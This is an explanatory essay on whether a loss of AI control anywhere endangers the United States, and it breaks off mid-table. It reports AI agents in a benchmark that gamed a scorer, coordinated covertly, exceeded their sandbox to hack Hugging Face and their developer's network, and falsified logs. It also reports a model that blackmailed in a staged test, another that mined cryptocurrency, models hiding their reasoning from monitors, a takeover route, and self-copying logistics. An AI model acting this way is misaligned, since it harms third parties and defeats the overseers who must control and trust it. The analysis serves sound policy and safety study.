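# The argument that a loss of AI control anywhere endangers the United States

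## What the argument says and who makes it

In the American debate over how to govern artificial intelligence, some argue that if a capable enough AI system escapes the control of the people who run it, Americans are at risk whether the system comes from California, Beijing or somewhere else. Careful American companies and good American laws would then not be enough to keep the country safe. Members of Congress, a former Pentagon official and a research institute in Berkeley have each made some version of this argument, though they differ a good deal in how much they claim.

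Jill Tokuda, a Democratic congresswoman from Hawaii, stated the argument unusually directly on 25 June 2025, at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). She asked whether states such as China or Russia might lose control of their own advanced AI systems, and whether that could have global consequences "regardless of whether we get our own houses into order". Then she asked whether any country that lost control of its AI, "including our own", might leave the whole world to deal with a system that nobody controls. She had no time left for a reply, so she requested one in writing. One of the three witnesses, Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at the AI developer Anthropic, sent the committee written answers that September. *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025) contains his answers to two other members on military norms, export controls and Chinese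 models, but no answer to Tokuda.

The hearing transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), is mostly about how to beat China, and covers chips, smuggling, electricity and market share. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, predicted that the first country to reach artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, would probably be the superpower of the century. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist and another of the witnesses, said the United States could fail in two ways, by slowing down out of fear or by letting China take its innovations. Both men saw the danger as America coming second. Tokuda's question makes sense only if there is also a danger that America would still face if it came first.

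Two other speakers came close to her position. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip of humans fighting a machine army and said no one should release AI, American or Chinese, "until we know it is safe". He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require artificial general intelligence (AGI) to align with human values and obey the laws that apply to people. By AGI he meant AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and can act without human intervention. Yet in the same speech he warned that China wanted to dominate AGI to "surveil and suppress us", a fear about a government that keeps control of its AI.

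Mark Beall separated the two fears more clearly. He helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He described one race with China for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, which he wanted America to win, and another towards superintelligence, which he called a race of "humanity against time". In his written testimony, Beall (2025) said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and that the world could face "an existential crisis" if any nation develops superintelligence in today's conditions. In his spoken testimony, he left out the line about survival and said "a crisis" instead of "an existential crisis".

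Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter report from the same week, judged that the members of Congress showed a grasp of the subject that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier, but noted that the hearing still centred on beating China. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher about most of the discussion, but he praised Tokuda's question and regretted that she had asked two others first.

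### What counts as losing control

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Making one takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in data centres, which people in the field call compute. Clark told the committee that the whole competition "runs on compute". The finished model is stored as a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish their models' weights for anyone to download, run and change. These are called open-weight models, and a developer cannot recall one after publishing it. An AI agent is a model set up to take actions over many steps, such as running programs or using websites. Agents matter here because a model that only answers questions needs a person to carry out any harm.

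Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Both conditions are necessary. At the hearing, Clark described a test in which Anthropic had its Claude Opus 4 model work as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, it threatened to expose him. Anthropic plainly does not want the model to behave this way, but the researchers could end the staged exercise at any moment, so they had not lost control of the model.

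The same hearings supply examples of four other troubles that people often run together with this one.

- Misuse is harm done by people who direct an AI system on purpose. The system obeys, and that is the problem. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, reported that when Anthropic put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 model, it refused only 4, where two Claude models refused 13 and 12.
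- Theft puts a model, or its abilities, into other hands. In April 2026 the same committee held a hearing on what it called China's campaign to steal America's AI edge. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026) describes questions there about distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. A thief who can run and stop the copy is in control of it.
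- Hostile use by a state is what Krishnamoorthi had in mind when he showed a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun and asked members to imagine it aimed at an American soldier. An army whose robots shoot when ordered to has not lost control.
- Ordinary malfunction covers errors that an operator can find and fix. Krishnamoorthi's example was a therapy chatbot that encouraged a teenager who talked of getting rid of his parents. It could hardly be a worse answer, but the company behind such a product can withdraw it the same afternoon.

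Misuse and loss of control can overlap. A thief with none of the original developer's safety tools might lose control of a stolen model, and a person could deliberately instruct an agent to copy itself and resist shutdown, which starts as misuse and may end with nobody in control. Still, the distinction was widely accepted well before 2025. Even the *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a sceptical think tank, listed accidents as one of three routes by which "God-like AI" might hypothetically destroy humanity. Beall blurs the distinction when he attributes the same disasters (ruined electricity grids, incurable viruses, emptied bank accounts) to systems "in the wrong hands or without guardrails". The first phrase is about misuse and the second can be about loss of control. The difference matters because a government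 can threaten or bargain with people who misuse a system, but when a system is uncontrolled there may be nobody to deter, and its makers may want it stopped as much as anyone.

Official definitions of loss of control differ mainly in breadth. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems for dangers including loss of control. Their broad definition covers a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, departs from the rules its designers or operators set, or alters its safety constraints without authorisation. The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, is written by a panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with the backing of some thirty governments.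 Its definition is much narrower, covering only scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear or practical way of regaining it.

Under the senators' definition, an agent that ignores an instruction and deletes some files is a loss-of-control case, even if an engineer shuts it down a minute later. The same incident falls far short of the panel's definition. The broad definition suits a testing programme, which needs to catch early signs, and the narrow one suits an assessment of extreme risks, which needs to isolate the extreme outcome. It is misleading to take the frequency of events from the broad definition and their severity from the narrow one, because loss of control could be common in the senators' sense without ever having happened in the panel's.

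### Four premises and a conclusion

Nobody at the hearing set the reasoning out in full. Put together from what the speakers said and assumed, it goes like this:

1. Some developer could lose control of an AI system able to do large-scale harm. (The loss premise.)
2. Such a system could act far beyond the country of the people who built it. (The reach premise.)
3. The country of origin does not protect Americans from the harm. (The origin premise.)
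4. The United States could not dependably stop the harm once it arrived. (The defence premise.)
5. Therefore a loss of control anywhere endangers the United States.

The reach premise and the origin premise look alike, but one can be false even if the other is true. The reach premise concerns whether the system can get at computers, money or people on another continent. The origin premise concerns whether anything about the builder would spare Americans even if it can, such as stricter laws, a government that steps in quickly, or the values that developers train into a model. Someone could accept that a runaway system would cross any border and still think that American-built systems are much less likely to run away. This is roughly the position of Clark, who told the committee that the United States can manage this kind of risk at home but not in China.

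The speakers gave the four premises very unequal attention. Beall and Clark both argued for the loss premise, Beall by reporting that Nobel and Turing Award winners fear humans may lose control of very advanced systems, and Clark by citing the blackmail test. Beall's list of disasters, which includes global grids and every bank account in the world, implies the reach premise. Krishnamoorthi's demand that American and Chinese AI meet the same standard fits with the origin premise but does not prove it. Hardly anyone addressed the defence premise. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, asked whether the country was ready for an AI-accelerated cyberattack, but according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's transcript, Mahnken replied that he worried China's leaders might put too much faith in AI and stumble into a war. The conclusion depends most on the defence premise, because if American defences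 were dependable, the country would still be fairly safe even if the other three premises were true.

Some simple arithmetic shows why supporters think that good conduct at home is not enough. Suppose that *n* developers each have a chance *p* of losing control of a dangerous system in a given period, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If ten developers each have a 1% chance of losing control of a system (an invented figure for illustration), the chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. If five of the ten are American and become perfectly safe, the chance falls to about 4.9%, and further American caution can't lower it. This limit is the point of Tokuda's phrase about getting "our own houses into order". The later premises reduce the total. If there is a 50% chance that such a system could reach the United States, and a 50% chance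 that American defences would then fail, the original 9.6% falls to 2.4%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. Developers copy one another's methods, so their failures will tend to occur together, which for any given *p* lowers the chance that at least one fails. Copying also means that developers in Hangzhou may well adopt a safety technique that works in California, in which case American effort does lower the foreign share of the risk. The calculation is best used to see what each premise contributes. It cannot produce an estimate, because nobody has good values for any of the inputs.

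### The weak version and the strong one

The weak version of the argument concludes only that a sufficiently capable uncontrolled system, built anywhere, would put Americans at some risk. Each of the four premises merely has to be possible, so this version is hard to deny but not very useful on its own. It holds even if the chance of harm is one in a billion, and no legislator would change foreign policy over a risk that small. Legislators need to know whether the risk is comparable to the other dangers that national security agencies plan for, and the weak version does not show this.

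The strong version also claims that the danger is equal wherever the system comes from, that any such event would be a catastrophe, or both. Several of the people quoted above accept at most one of these claims. Beall says that "any" nation's superintelligence could bring on a crisis but adds "particularly a hostile nation", so he does not treat all origins as equal. thezvi holds that in the race to superintelligence "the default result is that everyone loses", even if America gets there first, and that this is more likely if China does. thezvi therefore accepts the second claim but not the first. Tokuda asked questions and asserted neither.

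Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, assert both. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding at all like today's, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had already told senators in 2023 to expect humanity to "lose control of the future" to very capable AI (*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*).

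Yudkowsky and Soares start from how modern AI systems are made. Developers do not write a system line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and they cannot tell from the result what its aims are. Beall similarly told the committee that AI systems "are not really built. They are grown." Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this kind of training gives a system drives that match what its makers wanted during training but diverge from it once the system has far more power and many more options. In their view, a superintelligence with such drives would have uses for the planet's matter and energy that leave no room for people. Humans would lose the resulting conflict, and since the first failure would kill everyone, no one could learn from it and try again.

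None of these steps depends on the builder's nationality. They concern the method, and American and Chinese developers use broadly the same one, so the two authors can claim that the danger is equal without comparing the countries. Assuming superintelligence also largely supports the reach and defence premises, because a system that outthinks every human institution could presumably cross borders and get past defences. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the loss premise. Someone who thinks that training can produce reliably well-behaved systems, or that developers will notice bad drives while they can still correct them, has no reason to accept the rest. The claims about what a superintelligence would want and do are also argued from principle, since there has been none to observe. The thesis covers only superintelligence. An agent that escaped its operators and spent months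 breaking into hospitals and banks would be uncontrolled and seriously dangerous to Americans, but the book's reasoning does not show that it would be catastrophic or even hard to contain. For less capable systems like this, all four premises need their own evidence.

### Why the case is about American security

Advocates who deal with Congress regularly tend to focus on the danger to Americans, even though the argument implies that everyone on Earth is in danger. MIRI did not single out Americans in 2023, when Bourgon wrote to the senators about the challenges that humanity faces. The June 2025 hearing suggests several reasons for the narrower framing.

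The plainest reason is the audience. A committee set up to examine competition with the Chinese Communist Party has a mandate to protect the United States, so a witness who wants it to act has to connect the danger to that mandate. A witness can also lose credibility by talking about humanity's survival. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, brought up the past roles of Anthropic staff at a philanthropic foundation and in the Biden administration, and asked Clark how the company handled conflicts of interest. He answered that its goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on". thezvi took the exchange to mean that such a committee treats concern about extinction as a suspect motive and concern about market share as patriotic. He called Clark's answer disappointing but granted that Clark was in a difficult position.

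The security framing also answers the most common objection to AI safety rules, which is that China will keep developing AI whatever America does. Mahnken saw this as a reason not to let worries about what might go wrong hamper the country. In Tokuda's question, the same fact is a reason for concern, because if Chinese developers are not careful enough, their accidents become an American problem. The framing also makes talks with Beijing easier to defend. Beall recommended a "narrow dialogue" on superintelligence as a matter of self-interest, while promising that America would outcompete China and assuring members that he was not proposing friendship. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also treats the subject as one for national security planners.

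Beall has kept to this approach. In April 2026 Carrier Management (2026) reported on a meeting of lawmakers and AI experts. At the time of the meeting, a new model's apparent ability to break into banks and government agencies was in the news. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Beall attended, and SecurityWeek attributes to him a warning that the country risked losing its competitive edge.

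The framing can work against those who use it, because a listener who hears that Chinese AI could endanger Americans may well conclude that America must build the same thing first. Yudkowsky and Soares think that would bring on the disaster they describe. Krishnamoorthi's speech, which brings up a machine army and a Chinese robot dog within a few minutes of each other, could be taken as a case for building AI faster or for preventing a loss of control.

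## Have developers lost control of AI systems, in America and in China?

The loss premise holds that some developer could lose control of an AI system able to do large-scale harm. In 2025 its supporters relied mostly on theory and on staged exercises such as Anthropic's blackmail test. By the end of 2026 they could also point to real events, the most serious of which was an attack by OpenAI's models on another company.

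### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts downloadable AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program it is given and retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had also reduced the models' usual safeguards to find out the most they could do.

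Agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the AI evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, now a public product, accounted for around 5% of the activity.

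The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Agents executed their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports a total of about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days. The agents also got into accounts on four other online services. The known damage was modest for such a deep intrusion. The security company Recorded Future noted in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently related to hacking benchmarks, and that Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to the models and software it distributes to the public.

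Hugging Face's staff detected and contained the intrusion, reported it to the FBI and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intruder had touched its data. At the time, OpenAI's agents were also moving through OpenAI's internal network, where they read 956 stored secrets and eventually gained administrator control of a research cluster. On 19 July a security alert prompted OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test runs. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and publicly identified itself as the source on 21 July. Forlini (2026) gives a day-by-day timeline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

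OpenAI had missed several chances to find out sooner. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and other agents reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Engineers rebuilt it, incidentally wiping the message board, and the company restarted its tests before the people in charge understood what the board was for. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board.

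OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, called the incident a "warning shot" and blamed both the company's training and its security. During training, some models had cheated by probing the systems around them and had been rewarded for it, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its agents, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It later estimated that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the models were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI locked away the research model and paused one stage of training on its newest models. In late August, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

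In the following weeks, two other American developers, Anthropic and Meta, disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### Why the agents attacked

These models write out their reasoning as they work, so investigators could read the reasons the agents gave for their actions. In July OpenAI said that the models had gone after the test's solutions in Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were instead trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got the flag.

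OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier, and the attack could not have raised their scores.

The agents persisted because they were working on hard tasks, and OpenAI had given some of them a very large budget for reasoning and no good way to give up. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 were probably impossible. The 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents became more reckless the longer they worked. Several recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", then carried on because of the goal. Another hesitated until a second agent posted "GO", which it took for authorisation. Others refused, and a few sabotaged the transfer of private data. The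 same training produced agents that joined the attack and agents that objected to it, and OpenAI did not know in advance which it would get.

### Kimi K3 and ROME

The Chinese cases are smaller. In August 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got out of a sandbox during a test of its cybersecurity skills. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, and The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) both identify the tester as Frontier Security, an American firm that had built the sandbox with software from the British government's AI Security Institute. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), says the model bypassed "a British AI Security Institute testing sandbox", which wrongly suggests that the institute ran the test.

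A setup mistake had left the sandbox open to the internet. Kimi K3 found the connection, downloaded the benchmark's answer key and read off the solution, without attacking anyone. Frontier Security, not Moonshot, was operating the model, and nothing suggests that Frontier Security had any trouble ending the test. The model cheated, but this falls short of loss of control.

Frontier Security thought the case more worrying than the American ones in one respect, which is that anyone can download Kimi K3. Yaron Singer, the company's chief executive, said the model's missing guardrails made it "a very good hacking model". That worry is mainly about misuse rather than loss of control. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) points out that the answers were freely available online, so the model had no need to break into anything. Its relatively good behaviour is therefore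 weak evidence of restraint. It may also have been less able to do harm. In government tests, it got through a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the best publicly released closed models succeeded six or seven times.

ROME is better evidence for the loss premise, because the trouble arose inside the developer's own systems and nobody was testing for it. Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, built ROME as an agent for programming and other multi-step work. Their technical report *Let It Flow*, from the end of 2025, describes how the company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the servers on which they were training it. They first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. When the alarms continued, they compared the times with their training records and found that the agent was responsible. It had connected to an outside computer and used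 some of the chips meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to and no task required it.

The researchers called the behaviour a side effect of trial-and-error training, then tightened the sandbox and added training on safe behaviour. They published few details, so outsiders can't tell how much ROME mined or what led it to try. ROME was also fairly small and much less capable than frontier models. The case therefore supports the half of the premise that says developers can find their systems doing things they never intended, but provides little evidence for the half about large-scale harm.

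Two cases from China and those from three American companies provide little evidence about which country's developers are more careful, because the number of known incidents depends partly on who chooses to disclose them. OpenAI, for example, had no legal duty to publish as much as it did, as the newsletter Platformer pointed out.

### How often models cheat, and what the staff fear

Test results make the incidents look less like freak events. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July that every model it had tried on its cybersecurity tests attempted to cheat at least some of the time, by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%.

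In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 25 scenarios. These are its lowest cheating rate, its two highest, and the rates of two other leading models:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
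| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The institute and Gray Swan used different tests, so the two OpenAI figures don't show a fall from 12.6% to 0.8%. But one company's models had rates of 8% and 63%, so a high rate is not a fixed property of the technology or of a developer. However, the agents in the July attack spent days reasoning about how a scorer would judge them. A model that good at reasoning about tests might cheat less when it suspects it is being tested, and a low score alone cannot rule that out.

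The most alarming testimony is about models that outsiders cannot test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that the models have proved difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first.

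OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports that last point, because OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

This evidence is weaker than the documents on the July attack, because the sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot check what happened in the internal tests. But the sources are closer to the systems than anyone else who has spoken, and it would be odd to discount them entirely because they cannot publish their data.

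### What the incidents prove

The July attack clearly meets the first condition for loss of control, because the agents acted against OpenAI's intentions. The second condition, that the operators cannot reliably correct or stop the system, is harder to judge. OpenAI could have ended the runs at any time if it had known what was happening. But from 8 July to 19 July it didn't know anything was wrong, so it could not correct it. The fairest description is that OpenAI lost control for about eleven days through inattention and then regained it.

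That counts as a loss of control under Hawley and Blumenthal's broad definition, but not under the International AI Safety Report's narrow one, which requires that people have no clear way of regaining control. OpenAI's wording is closer to the narrow definition. OpenAI wrote that models are reaching a level of capability that "could allow for real loss of control", which implies that this case was something less.

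None of the cases shows a system resisting being stopped. OpenAI described no agent that tried to keep running when the company began to shut down the tests. Some agents even volunteered to end their own runs early, at the risk of failing their tasks, so that others in a group nobody had set up could learn how the scorer reacted. A drive for self-preservation would not produce that behavior.

The evidence on power-seeking is less clear. OpenAI reported that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the "collective". ROME's mining also looks like an attempt to acquire resources. People who worry about loss of control have long predicted such behavior, reasoning that access and money help with almost any goal. But the OpenAI agents' larger aim in the July case was still to pass a test, and Alibaba's researchers gave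 no sign that ROME had a use for the coins. Neither case shows a system seeking power for itself or planning to keep it.

Concealment is another near miss. The agents researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained some falsified entries, all small-scale. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt reported that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But if they had used the same tricks thoroughly, the tricks would also have misled a person reviewing the records.

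Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks this distinction offers little comfort. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, she judged that the incident was "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier. In the route she had in mind, agents would first set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, then draw newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents would end up controlling the company. She expected frontier agents to be capable of the first step within about six months.

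Her argument is stronger on ability than on motive. In July hundreds of agents divided up work, kept at it for days and got deep into two companies' networks, and a group with those skills could plausibly hide if it tried. On motive, she extrapolates from agents that cheat on simple tests to agents that cheat on a grand scale, and then to agents with a reason to stay hidden from people indefinitely. Agents have already cheated on a grand scale. There is so far only an argument that they will have a reason to stay hidden, although developers who wait for proof may get it too late to be useful.

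The loss premise's remaining condition is only that a system be able to do large-scale harm, and the agents in the July attack came close to meeting it. They harvested credentials across several of Hugging Face's server clusters, and many developers build on what the company distributes. An intruder with that much access who wanted to do damage might have done a lot. The harm stayed small partly because Hugging Face reacted and partly because the agents had a different goal.

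### Is AI a normal technology?

The best-developed case against the loss premise is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They see AI as a technology that can change the world as electricity and the internet did, not as something like a separate species. They offer this view as a description of AI today, a forecast for the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough.

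Three arguments support this. Organisations adopt new technology slowly and tend to trust it with important work only after it has worked well on less important tasks, which gives them time to notice faults. Engineers in other industries also have many ways to control machines that do not depend on the machine having good aims, such as narrow permissions, constant monitoring and automatic cut-outs. Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. However capable a system is, it can do little harm without access to things that matter, and people decide what access to give it.

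Much of the July attack fits their account. OpenAI had ignored alarms and left its monitors off, and it later found that its ordinary product controls would have made a large difference. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues that "very basic engineering practices" would have prevented the incident. She also argues that talk of rogue machines lets the company escape responsibility while making its products look powerful. Recorded Future observed that the agents' techniques were largely familiar from human hackers.

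Khlaaf is right about the negligence, but it is not clear how much this weakens the loss premise. The premise is that some developer *could* lose control, whether or not that developer is competent, and a world with many developers will include some careless ones. If one of the best-funded AI companies in the world neglected basic precautions while testing a model's ability to hack, it would be optimistic to expect all the others to do better.

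The attack also weakens two of the supporting arguments. Slow adoption offered no protection, because the harm came from a research model that no customer had ever used. OpenAI had not decided to give the agents access to Hugging Face or to most of its own network, but they took it. The distinction between capability and power is less clear when the capability is hacking, which is largely a way of getting access that nobody has granted.

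A second reply is that capability is growing faster than reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which Kapoor and Narayanan of the normal-technology camp co-wrote with other researchers, tested 14 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The two Princeton researchers take this as a reason to expect slow adoption, since businesses will not hand important work to agents that fail unpredictably. Supporters of the loss premise worry because developers run their newest agents internally long before any cautious business would buy them. Mills quotes a similar warning that Anthropic's alignment lead posted in September, that development is "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

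GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% suggests that some failure rates are falling, but the number of failures can still rise. If a developer cuts the rate of serious misbehaviour tenfold while running fifty times as many agents, it will see five times as many incidents, and each may do more damage if the agents are more capable. OpenAI's July incident happened even though only a small share of its agents ever found the message board.

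Much therefore depends on whether monitoring keeps up with the models. OpenAI's main remedy after the attack was to monitor far more of its agents' written reasoning, which works well on the July transcripts. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models have begun to hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for the monitors. If the sources are right, the precaution that would have stopped the Hugging Face attack is already becoming less effective on the models where it is most needed.

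## How an uncontrolled system could cross borders

The agents that attacked Hugging Face sent commands to another company's servers while their models kept running on OpenAI's chips. Servers in Frankfurt or Singapore would have been just as exposed. The reach premise, that an uncontrolled system could act far beyond the country where it was built, therefore doesn't depend on an AI copying itself onto the internet. Copying is one of six ways a system could reach other countries, and probably not the easiest.

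### Acting from where it already runs

To do harm over the internet, a system needs a connection, enough skill to break into other people's machines, and operators who fail to notice. It needs no money or new hardware, because its developer already pays for the chips. The developer can try to contain it with a sandbox, monitors and limits on outgoing traffic, but OpenAI's precautions failed in July 2026. The other obstacle is the target's own security. National borders matter little, since hackers in China have worked from behind the country's internet filter for decades.

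People already direct AI-run attacks across borders. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a defence contractor that sells cyber services, mentions suspected Chinese state hackers who reportedly used autonomous tools that August against several government bodies in another Asian country. Some targets are also very poorly protected. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services and old stolen passwords to get into devices with weak passwords and no second login check. In both cases people misused AI, but the same commands would work if an AI system issued them without human direction.

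The best evidence on AI hacking skill comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which announced the results of its hardest hacking test on 1 December 2026. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier AISI networks contained a weak path for models to find. Zero Energy had no intentionally planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

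Each model started with a computer attached to the network, no login for the company's systems, and one objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research division's machines. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the typical times and costs:

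| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for a small part of the July attack, failed every time. Progress has been quick. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026.

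Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The most important is probably that no person or AI was watching the network for intruders, although it ran automatic protection software. Fifteen hours gives a competent security team a lot of time to notice an intruder. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services directly, when they were supposed to break into the outer machines first. The institute had switched off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

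The institute also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, the controls meant to stop them from helping with attacks. That matters a lot for predicting what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, because developers themselves reduce these safeguards for testing, as OpenAI had done in July. Some of the differences from real networks may also have made the test harder. Zorz notes that the test network had no real users and no clutter of old systems. An intruder in a real company can trick the staff or look for a forgotten server.

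Results on real products are less one-sided. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, covers attempts to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the top level, Elite. A system with these skills could get into many organisations abroad, though perhaps not the best-protected ones. The security experts interviewed in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) think that familiar security measures can largely control the danger, but the reach premise still holds wherever defenders have not adopted those measures.

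### Copying itself to other hardware

To survive the loss of its original servers, or to run more copies than its developer allows, a system has to obtain its own weights, send them to other computers and run them there. The size of the weights file puts some physical limits on this.

A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, fills a file of about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, at one byte per parameter. The time needed to send the file is its size divided by the connection speed. The minimum number of chips needed to hold it is its size divided by 80 gigabytes, the memory of a common type of AI chip. The table compares this model with a compressed version and a much smaller model.

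| Model | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 100 megabits per second | 80-gigabyte chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 13 |
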